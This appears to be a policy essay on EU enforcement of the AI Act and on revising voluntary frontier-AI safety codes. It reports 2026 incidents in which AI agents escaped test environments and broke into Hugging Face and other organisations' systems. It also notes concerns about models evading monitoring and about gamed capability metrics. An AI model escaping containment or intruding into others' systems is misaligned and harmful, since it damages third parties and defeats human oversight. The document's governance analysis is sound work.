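On 16 July 2026 the model-hosting platform Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later OpenAI said the agent ran on OpenAI models, which had escaped a restricted test environment, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to three outside organisations during security tests.

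Accounts differ on how the EU learned of the incidents. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission privately before the incidents became public. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the AI Act, which sounds more like a formal report than a courtesy. But Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the Act provided no clear channel for reporting such an incident.

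These accounts are consistent if OpenAI reported the incident as a precaution, without accepting that it had to. The timing is less clear, because the official did not say whether "public" referred to 16 July, when the intrusion became public, or 21 July, when OpenAI's part in it did. If OpenAI told the Commission only after 16 July, the Commission first learned of the attack from the victim's public announcement.

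On 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers in the EU, found the title a little misleading. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions on their duties under Article 55. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies, including developers that had not published the required summary of their training data, also received questions about copyright.

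The AI Office's August requests went beyond the July incidents to several subjects with the least public evidence, including the security of model weights, on which the White House study had found little. This was a sensible use of the new power, because the office could collect comparable answers from several providers without first accusing any of them of a breach.

By early September, OpenAI's models had been involved in another hacking incident, this time against a German website, according to MLex. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, according to the European Commission's page on the panel. Virkkunen told the panel that the first requests also covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

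Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. The AI Office's ability to insist when voluntary answers fall short is the clearest difference so far between the EU code and the other codes.

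In November Uuk described further questions from the Commission to the two companies. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, adds that neither company immediately commented. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December the Commission had not announced that it had opened proceedings.

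### Does the law cover tests before release?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market or in service, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. The main legal question in the case is whether the exemption protects OpenAI and Anthropic.

Küsters, an expert at the think tank CEP, thinks the Hugging Face incident probably falls within the exemption. The duty to report serious incidents applies to providers whose models are on the market, but this model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Küsters sees this as a problem because the most demanding tests take place before release, so the exemption covers some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development. A practical argument for the exemption is that a company that risks a fine whenever a dangerous test goes wrong may run fewer such tests.

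Others reject such a broad reading. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told MLex that the Act cannot create a "regulatory black hole" when an experimental agent leaves a controlled environment. An agent inside another company's live systems is operating in the real world. OpenAI could answer that it never planned a real-world test, and that an accident does not turn an internal test into one.

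The small-business association DIGITAL SME argues more narrowly that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe, so OpenAI already had duties to secure it and to report serious incidents. The Next Web also reports that Sol was one of two models that took part.

The Commission has suggested a third possibility to MLex, that using a model internally might count as placing it on the market. It plans to decide case by case. That reading would cover much of what developers do with new models before release. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, said a case-by-case approach does not give companies enough legal certainty. He thinks the Act needs an update if the exemption turns out to be broad.

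The argument about Sol seems the strongest, because it does not require a new meaning for "market". But it applies to only one of OpenAI's two models, and the Commission would have to show that duties attached to a released model also cover a laboratory test of it. For Anthropic, the answer depends on which models were involved and whether customers could already use them.

The companies would probably also argue that they cannot be fined for incidents that happened before 2 August, when the power to fine took effect, even though the legal duties were already a year old by then. A failure that continued into August, such as an inadequate risk assessment that nobody corrected, would be easier to punish. This may be one reason the Commission asked how the companies had changed their practices.

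The EU code may cover more than the law here. Signatories promised to apply safeguards throughout a model's life and to report serious incidents, so the AI Office could conclude that OpenAI or Anthropic fell short of the code even if the exemption protects them from a fine. The Office could then do little more than take the first steps available under any voluntary code, which are to ask questions, publish its findings and press for a correction. Küsters suggests using the code, or guidance on Article 55, to specify how companies should report serious incidents that occur in tests before release. That would be quicker than amending the Act.

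### Too few people, too slow?

In June 2026 about 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes that the New York Times gave the same figure for the office's safety unit in September. The experts who drafted the code expected the rules on systemic risk to cover about 5 to 15 providers. That would leave between three and eight people for each provider, including those who write guidance or answer letters, whereas METR has six people inside Anthropic alone.

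The shortage dates back to at least 2025, when Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the office had a budget of €46.5 million, while the UK's AI safety institute had started with £100 million. At least two of the EU office's staff left for the British institute that year. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Christoph cites, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, which would be a large increase if most of them join the safety unit.

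Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said after the summer's incidents that enforcement was "not on the level" it should be and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-changing technology. According to Uuk, the civil society groups that wrote to EU leaders in November want the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to market removal and fines. Martino Lena sees a deeper problem in the AI Office's reliance on definitions that providers partly set themselves when it enforces the rules. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, but this added access alone will not fix that problem.

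The EU says the law is powerful enough because it makes companies assess and reduce risks under threat of heavy fines or bans (AFP, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, 2026). The Commission is also drawing on its scientific panel and on specialised AI safety firms (Bertuzzi, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). Outsiders can fill gaps in expertise, but officials still have to decide what to ask, judge the answers and defend a decision in court.

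The office has moved at least as fast as is usual for EU enforcement, sending its first requests within three weeks. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its first proceedings against X within months of the rules taking effect, and none of its early cases led to a fine in the first year. Proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January would roughly match that pace.

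Even that pace may be too slow for AI. A decision in 2027 may concern models that nobody uses any more, and the attack on the German website emerged while the Commission was still gathering information. The Commission can take interim measures in urgent cases, but by its own account it had only requested information. It could at least ask both companies to commit now to specific changes in how they contain models during tests, before settling the argument about July or the dispute over the research exemption.

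Politics may also slow the Commission down. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the Commission fined Google $1 billion in July under another digital law, according to The Next Web. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the US government might treat AI enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests too. Most leading providers are American, so almost any serious case carries this risk.

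The AI Office has so few staff that it also has to choose what to neglect. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned Bertuzzi against "headline-driven" enforcement that covers only cyberattacks and loss of control, at the expense of fundamental rights and harm to society. The warning is fair, but the July incidents were actual intrusions into other organisations' systems, and if the office set them aside, it would struggle to persuade companies that it enforces anything. The copyright requests show that it has not worked only on security. It has said less in public about discrimination or privacy, where a shortage of staff could easily go unnoticed.

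## Revising a code so that it gets stronger

The intrusions of July 2026 happened during tests of AI models, and lawyers still disagree about whether the rules on incidents cover such tests. The AI Office can ask the companies more questions, but the next company won't know what it has to report unless the rules are reworded.

Codes also need revision because tests become outdated. Anthropic's first safety framework, from September 2023, relied on tests chosen in advance. A year later the company dropped that approach, partly because its most accurate tests kept changing. Better practices also emerge, and SaferAI's study found that most companies had yet to adopt the best wording already published.

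However, a company that is free to strengthen a commitment can usually also weaken it. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has gone through nine versions in under three years, which include clear examples of both.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, with an exception if a competitor took fewer precautions. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with a list of the company's own plans and a list of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. The current version, 3.4 (2026), keeps this division.

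The difference is large for AI that can take over AI research. The industry list recommends security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND, enough to stop very well-resourced attackers from stealing the model. Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work and test its safeguards. An assessor could check whether Anthropic ran the projects, but could not find it in breach for falling short of the recommended RAND level.

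Anthropic's reason is competition, which weakens all voluntary codes. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen.

Two promises to delay remain, and both depend on what competitors do. If Anthropic clearly leads in developing a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their level of protection, delaying until it can do so. Neither promise covers a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in that case.

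Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. GovAI is more sympathetic in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, concluding that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not keep. But it also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate countermeasures.

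Both views have some merit. A promise that Anthropic would have abandoned under pressure was worth less than it seemed, but it gave outsiders a clear standard for judging the company. Although the rewrite removed this promise, the most important one for that purpose, it gave outsiders more evidence about Anthropic's conduct by adding risk reports every three to six months. METR's reviews of those reports have since found real weaknesses.

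### Old and new wording side by side

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public log of revisions to its policy, and the policy ends with a more detailed log. Each entry in the last column of this table concerns only the provision in its row.

| Date | Before | After | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Full testing after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Weaker |
| October 2024 | No threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | A threshold for it | Stronger |
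| May 2025 | Security standard leaves out only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | Leaves out all sophisticated or state-compromised insiders | Weaker |
| February 2026 | A promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable | Company plans, plus recommendations for the industry | Weaker |
| April 2026 | Trustees have no stated power over outside reviews | Trustees can request a review and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
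| July 2026 | All staff with regular clearance see the full risk report | At least 200 employees see it | Weaker |
| July 2026 | No duty to disclose redactions | The public version must disclose each one | Stronger |

The April 2026 change is probably the most useful improvement for outsiders. It lets the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's management that helps choose its board, ask for a full outside review earlier than the policy would otherwise require one. The policy requires a review only when a risk report covers a highly capable model and has had important information redacted.

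The longer testing interval followed a missed deadline. Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that it had finished its latest tests three days late, decided that the lapse posed minimal risk, and then doubled the interval in the new version. The delay did no obvious harm, and the company's explanation, that rushed tests are worse tests, is plausible. Still, when a company misses its own deadline, judges the risk itself and then relaxes the rule, an outsider should review the change, even if the reasons are good.

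Company summaries can also make a change look smaller than it is. In its log, Anthropic describes the May 2025 change as a minor revision to a footnote. The company argued that the few employees capable of stealing a model did not much affect the risk. That may be right, but the White House commitments had called for companies to guard against insider threats, so a reader comparing the two texts would not consider the change minor.

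The log links to a redline, a copy that marks every change, for several versions but not for version 3.0, the most important revision. Version 3.0 was a complete rewrite, so a redline would be almost unreadable. A better record would list each old promise beside the wording that replaced it, or mark it as dropped.

Changes to a definition are even easier to miss. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated AI research in April and July 2026. The July version clarifies that a model does not cross the threshold if AI tools only offset a slowdown and keep progress steady. That is a reasonable reading of a threshold meant to detect runaway acceleration. But the same threshold defines a "highly capable" model, so it also determines when Anthropic must get an outside review and when its promises to delay apply.

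### Following a rival down, or up

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent measures. OpenAI adopted a similar clause in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025. Under that framework, as quoted by METR, OpenAI does not deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. However, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself if another developer releases a model at that level or above without comparable safeguards.

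To use the exception, OpenAI has to confirm rigorously that the release happened, judge that lower safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. Its safeguards must also stay more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that a careful company's safeguards prevent less harm once criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

OpenAI judges most of these conditions itself, and the last one, that its safeguards stay more protective than the competitor's, may require very little. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts to misuse a model, and a competitor's stop 20%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stopped only 30% and still meet the condition. A third company with the same clause could then compare itself with OpenAI and go down to 35%. The condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if each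 company considers how its decision affects the next company's.

Under Anthropic's current policy, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to do so, although it won't necessarily delay a release. A code could make that a general rule. For example, once two signatories had used a better practice for a year, it would become the minimum for everyone at the next review. Companies would find it hard to argue that the practice was impossible, because two of their competitors would already be using it.

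A target can also be raised once a company has met it. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects, and it replaced the goal of launching them with more detailed goals for running them. These are public goals rather than firm commitments, but a code could strengthen commitments in the same way.

### How the EU code changes

The AI Act directs the AI Office to encourage the review and adaptation of codes of practice, particularly as technical standards emerge. The EU code has a two-year limit for review, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Under the Act, the Office may invite providers and national authorities to help draw up a code, with support from independent experts, academics and civil society.

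Meanwhile, signatories discuss the existing text in the Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office set up on 2 February 2026 (*GPAI Signatory Taskforce*, 2026). The office chairs it, and most signatories have joined. Werner (2026), in *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*, explains that members exchange views on how to apply the code, comment on guidance and discuss new research, and may also gather views from outsiders. The taskforce meets at least once a year, and the AI Office publishes the participant list and high-level meeting summaries.

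The taskforce is a sensible place to learn that a measure does not work in practice. But its members are the companies that the code is supposed to constrain, and they could agree on a lenient reading of a measure without changing its text. Confidentiality also limits what the summaries can contain. The AI Office should therefore publish every interpretation it adopts, with its reasons, as it did in October with its document on who is responsible for risk inside a company. That document affects what signatories have to do, although the code's text has not changed.

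Companies revise their own safety frameworks much more often than the EU revises its code. Anthropic published five versions of its framework between February and July 2026. Measure 1.3 of the EU code requires each signatory to reassess its framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate, for instance after a serious incident. Every update must have a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed. A signatory can lower a commitment without anyone's consent, but the AI Office receives the new version and can challenge it.

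### A procedure for revisions

Whoever runs a code could combine the better parts of these arrangements. The periods below are suggestions.

1. Fix the dates before anyone signs. The administrator reviews the whole code once a year, and a serious incident triggers an extra review of the relevant commitment within 60 days.
2. Keep a log of problems. Every serious incident, audit finding and disputed score gets an entry under the commitment it concerns. At the next review, each entry leads either to new wording or to a published reason for keeping the old.
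3. Publish the old and new wording side by side, with a reason for each change and the name of whoever proposed it. Anthropic promises to publish a new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, which may leave outsiders no time to object. A code should allow at least a month.
4. Identify every change that lowers a commitment. The administrator looks for conduct that would have broken the old wording but would comply with the new.
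5. Send those changes to outside reviewers whom the signatories neither choose nor pay. The change goes ahead only if the reviewers agree and publish their reasons.
6. Ask each company to sign the new version, and list publicly which version each has signed. A company that refuses keeps its old promises until a stated date.

The fourth step usually gives a clear answer. For example, a developer that tested its model after five months would have broken Anthropic's 2023 rule but complied with the 2024 one, so the 2024 change lowered the commitment. The February 2026 rewrite also lowered the commitment, and the new reports it added would not have exempted the rewrite from review.

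A complete ban on lowering commitments would be a mistake. In 2024 Anthropic stopped automatically requiring stronger safeguards when its models reached a certain level of autonomy, because it had concluded that this level did not justify them. If companies could never correct such a threshold, they would set it too high or refuse to sign the code. But a lower standard should apply only to models whose training starts after the change, so that a company can't exempt its newest model by rewriting a threshold the model has already crossed.

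Deciding who approves a stronger commitment is harder. If every signatory has to agree, the least willing company sets the standard for all. If the administrator decides alone, companies may leave, as Twitter left the EU's disinformation code. A two-thirds vote of signatories would be a reasonable compromise, especially if outvoted companies could keep the old wording for a year.

### One commitment over three reviews

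The commitment drafted earlier on outside testing gives an evaluator access to a model at least 30 days before the public can use it. The example below uses invented evidence to show how three yearly reviews might change that commitment.

| Review | What the log showed | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | In four of twelve releases, the evaluator got the version without safeguards only in the last week | The 30 days start when the evaluator has both versions |
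| Year 2 | A model broke into another company's systems during an internal test | The evaluator also gets access before the company runs the model with an internet connection |
| Year 3 | Every new model gets nearly full marks on the same test of biological knowledge | At least a third of the evaluator's tests must be ones the company has never seen |

In the third year, a company also asks to cut the access period from 30 days to 20, because evaluators now work faster. Under the fourth step this counts as a lower commitment, since giving 22 days' access would break the old rule but meet the new one. The outside reviewers find from the evaluators' statements that nine out of ten finished within 18 days. They accept the change on condition that the evaluator can extend the period to 30 days whenever the tests need it.

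The final version has a shorter deadline than the original and is much harder to satisfy with a superficial test. Each change addresses a recorded problem, so companies can see why they are being asked to do more.

### Can competitors agree on a limit?

OpenAI and Anthropic are now discussing a standard that would restrict their most important products. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal perplexity figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards.

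Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model reads the text piece by piece and gives a probability, p, to each piece that actually comes next. Over N pieces,

loss = −(1/N) × the sum of ln(p), and perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and one that always gives it a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, so a limit on capability would be a perplexity that companies agreed not to go below.

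Eight days later, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed that developers adopt limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but that passing each one would require proof of adequate safeguards. This requirement for proof would tighten. OpenAI's post did not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

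Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, describes these drawbacks.

The main problem is that loss covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and gets feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137 on a broad index of capability, against 149 for o3. A limit set between their losses would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

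Companies could also easily game the measure by training a model in a way that worsens its loss without making it less capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

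A cap on perplexity might still slow progress considerably. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates that models with downloadable weights improved about half as fast when perplexity stayed the same. If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would, because companies would put more effort into everything the cap did not cover.

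Scores are also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, models split text into pieces differently and learn from different data. An outside evaluator could reduce this problem by testing every model on the same secret text and calculating the loss per character, but this would not address deliberate gaming.

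Kaplan proposes tracking three things alongside loss: a model's capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Together these seem a better basis for a limit than loss alone, because a company would find it harder to improve a model in ways that none of the measures captured. But companies would also have more to dispute, and some of the evidence is hard to publish, as Anthropic's redactions to METR's November assessment showed.

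So far the two companies agree that a shared measure is worth having, and both have published figures that help their competitors, but they have not agreed on a number. An agreement would mean little unless it set a limit that one of their next models might reach, since a limit far beyond everyone's plans would require no change. They could set such a limit as early as January, when standards are due under the White House Accord, and Altman has suggested discussing perplexity in that context.

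Anthropic also has its own reason to want an outside evaluator to check the limit. Its policy commits it to match careful competitors only when it has strong evidence that all of them are careful. Measuring every leading developer's models against the same limit could provide some of that evidence, which would make the commitment much more likely to apply.

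## The case for and against binding obligations

If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a limit for their models, Meta and DeepSeek could still ignore it. A binding obligation is a duty set by law, so it would apply to them whether or not they agreed, and they would face a penalty for breaching it.

In November 2023, late in the negotiations on the AI Act, the EU's three largest member states wanted codes of conduct with no sanctions at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, because a rule is either mandatory or self-regulation. The final law included binding duties for general-purpose AI, which have applied since August 2025, so the predictions can now be compared with some evidence.

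### Companies that refuse to sign

When California's legislature passed SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, it found that the major developers had voluntarily adopted safety frameworks, but that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. It therefore concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. The finding appears in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of safety rules and real cases.

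The Seoul commitments bear this out, since eight of the twenty signatories had still not published a full framework ten months after the deadline. This shows that promises fail, but not that a law does better. The best test of that is a duty that covers signatories and non-signatories alike, such as the public summary of training content required by Article 53 of the AI Act. *GPAI Training Transparency*, from the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, lists and grades the summaries its researchers find. By December 2026 it included summaries from Meta, ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, none of which has signed the EU code. Meta's three summaries each got a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, as did most of Anthropic's, although Anthropic signed the whole code. On this duty, the law seems to have affected the companies that refused the code about as much as those that signed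 it.

It has not reached every company, as the list has no summary from Alibaba, Baidu or Huawei. A law also applies only in the market it governs. According to an essay from the National University of Singapore, most states lack the capacity to regulate frontier AI and will import rules written elsewhere.

### What caution costs

Companies cite competition as their reason for weakening their promises. In *Why and how to regulate Frontier AI?*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that regulation is necessary to "level the playing field and not reward the least safety-conscious AI labs". He adds that it would prevent an expensive backlash against the technology after an accident. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #36* stresses that pressure to earn profits can erode safety practices even at well-meaning developers. It cites former OpenAI board members Helen Toner and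 Tasha McCauley, who concluded that AI companies can't be trusted to govern themselves.

A law could relieve part of the competitive pressure, because a careful company would no longer lose sales to rivals that skip the same work. Anthropic, which cited competition when it loosened its promises in February 2026, ought to welcome a law that covers all its competitors.

Binding obligations can remove the disadvantage that careful companies face only if the law is also enforced against their less careful competitors. If a regulator checks only the well-known American developers, the careful company is still at a disadvantage and now has legal costs as well.

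### Evidence that a company would rather not give

When access is voluntary, developers set the terms, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) explains, and an assessor that hopes to see the next model has a reason to soften its conclusions about the current one. METR's published criticism of Anthropic shows that assessors can resist that pressure, but outsiders cannot tell how often they do.

In a November letter, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain asked EU leaders for a way to check providers' claims, basing their case on events in 2026. According to Uuk's summary, they see a "seismic shift" in risk, because the latest models can carry out dangerous cyberattacks and some systems escaped control and attacked European computers. The first months of enforcement partly support their case, because the AI Office could insist on more when OpenAI's and Anthropic's voluntary answers fell short.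 Whether the later answers were better is not public.

### Changes of government and of strategy

After the 2024 US election, a reporter asked the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments whether they would keep them under President Trump. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia gave a fairly clear yes, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI and Amazon spoke about working with the new administration. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought the companies would probably continue much of the work. The study that scored the commitments stopped at the end of 2024, so its results can't show which of them was right.

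Laws change too. Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported that nearly 50 chief executives asked the European Commission in July 2025 for a two-year pause on parts of the AI Act, including duties for general-purpose models. Those duties took effect on time, but the EU later postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems to 2027 and 2028. Law is still more durable than a promise, mostly because legislators have to amend it in public, whereas a company can quickly rewrite its safety framework.

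### People who never agreed to the risk

One argument for binding obligations is that a company and its customers can accept a risk for themselves but not for strangers. This argument doesn't depend on how well voluntary codes work on average. Hugging Face, for example, had no say in whether OpenAI's models should be tested in an environment they could escape from. A 2023 public statement hosted by the Vienna research centre CAIML compares AI rules with those that made food, medicine and aviation safer, and warns that self-regulation already failed democratic societies in the early years of social media.

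One reply is that injured strangers can sue. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, notes that good industry practice, which often begins as a voluntary commitment, can become the standard by which a court judges negligence. That would give a voluntary code some legal force without a new statute. Lawsuits are a decent remedy for a break-in when the culprit is known and the loss can be repaired, but a poor one for a disaster that kills thousands of people, since no developer could pay for the harm and compensation would come too late.

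The argument from consent shows that the law should provide some protection, but not which duties it should impose. Much of the case against binding obligations is about the choice of duties.

### Rules in a field that won't hold still

The most common objection to binding obligations is that a law locks in current practice while the technology keeps changing. A good example is the AI Act's exemption for research and testing, which lawyers have disputed since the intrusions of July 2026.

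Supporters of regulation accept much of this. Bengio says that the science of AI safety is still young and has not yet produced a way to give strong assurances. He therefore wants rules that reward companies for investing in that science rather than rules that prescribe particular tests. In early 2026 he also used the speed of AI as an argument for law, saying in Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* that capabilities were advancing much faster than ways of managing the risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Both sides agree that AI is advancing quickly but disagree about whether a slow law is worse than none.

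Wildeford proposes that companies first work out how to meet a voluntary goal. The methods that work then become normal practice, and legislators make them compulsory if too few companies follow. This order reduces the risk of writing a bad method into law, but it takes years. A general law that leaves the methods open has the drawback of giving developers discretion. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) finds that they keep significant discretion over what they report about internal use, especially under SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act.

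A related objection is that regulators know too little. The AI Office is short of staff, and Prović (2025) argues in *From Code to Compliance* that the EU code's success depends on whether the authorities have the political will and capacity to enforce it. But a purely voluntary code also needs skilled checkers, who come from the same small group of people. The shortage is a better reason to choose duties that an ordinary official can check, such as submitting incident reports on time, than to have no duties at all.

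### Small developers and open models

Legal costs are a heavier burden for a university laboratory than for a large company, which can spread them over billions in sales. The AI Act makes some allowance for this. Providers of free open-source models without systemic risk need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training content, and the expensive duties to test for systemic risk apply only to providers of the few most capable models.

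Small and open developers have done best on the training summary. One summary from Pleias, a French company, got the top grade for both transparency and usefulness. The Swiss AI Initiative and OpenLLM France also scored well above OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Some of these developers may have less to hide. Bria AI, for example, trains only on licensed data, so it has relatively little to disclose under the template. Still, the results suggest that this duty is not too much for a small team.

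Most smaller developers who share models seem to take little notice of the AI Act. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched more than four million descriptions of models, datasets and applications on Hugging Face, as well as a million discussions and 73 million records of changes, up to September 2026. Only about 1,500 items mentioned the Act. Many of these stated who was responsible for complying, often the user, but few explained how to comply. Some claimed that the Act did not apply.

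These figures suggest confusion about who the law covers. They don't measure its cost, because a developer may comply without mentioning the law, or may never publish a model for fear of it. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend clearer guidance, with templates and automated checks on the platform. That would probably help a lone developer more than another exemption would.

### Meta's objection

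Among companies that refused to sign the EU code, the best-known objection is Joel Kaplan's, that the code creates legal uncertainty and goes beyond the Act. Kaplan warned that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025). In the longer text, reproduced by Mondaq, he adds that this over-reach would "throttle" the development and release of frontier models in Europe and hold back European companies that build on them.

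The complaint is mainly about the code, and only indirectly about binding law. Meta objected that a supposedly voluntary text demanded more than the legislators had. Some lawyers had similar worries about the drafts. Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025) warned that the code threatened to undermine the Act. Kaplan may be partly right that the code goes further than the law, since its rules on serious incidents may well cover tests that the law exempts.

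Legal uncertainty is a weaker reason to refuse, because proving compliance in its own way is hardly more certain for Meta than following a text the Commission has approved. As for throttling, Meta has published the required training summaries for Muse Spark, Muse Image and Muse Glimmer, so it evidently still intends to offer models in Europe. Nor does it reject every EU code, since it accepted the one on labelling AI-made content in August 2026 (De Biase, 2026, *Anche Meta accetta lo standard europeo per la trasparenza dei contenuti*).

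### Less disclosure, or a move elsewhere

Binding obligations may lead companies to disclose less, because they can be fined for what they write. The first disclosures under California's law on training data, in January 2026, were general, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic followed the statute's phrase "high-level summary" closely and left out details of individual datasets, which companies regard as commercially sensitive. The European summaries are similarly lawyerly. For example, the Dublin researchers found statements that a company "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves unclear whether it did.

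However, companies were already becoming less open before the law, which weakens the case for blaming it. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which regularly scores what developers disclose, found a decline after some early improvement. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which has a co-author who helped write the EU code, suggests that the code was too new to have influenced that year's scores. A general fear of lawsuits may partly explain the decline, but the EU's fines can't, because none were possible yet.

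The other worry is that binding obligations will drive AI development elsewhere. The chief executives who asked for a pause warned that unclear and overlapping rules could "threaten the EU's competitiveness in the global AI race". In the United States, IBM told FedScoop that it would keep opposing "burdensome regulations", in which it included mandatory third-party audits. The Trump administration, which accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the code, would rather let AI firms regulate themselves.

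The EU's obligations for AI models apply to any provider that places a model on the European market, wherever it trained the model. A developer therefore cannot avoid them by relocating from Paris to California; to do that, it would have to give up its European customers. More realistic drawbacks are that Europeans get some models later or that investors prefer countries with fewer rules. Both would be hard to separate from the other factors that make Europe a difficult place to build an AI company.

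### Has conduct changed since August 2025?

The training summaries give the clearest before-and-after evidence because anyone can check whether a provider has published one. The duty to publish them took effect a year before the Commission could fine providers for failing to comply.

| Date | Could the Commission impose fines? | Summaries found | Summaries apparently missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January 2026 | No | 5 | No count, but none from most major providers |
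| 7 August 2026 | Yes, for five days | 39 | 20 |
| December 2026 | Yes, for four months | 80 | 46 |

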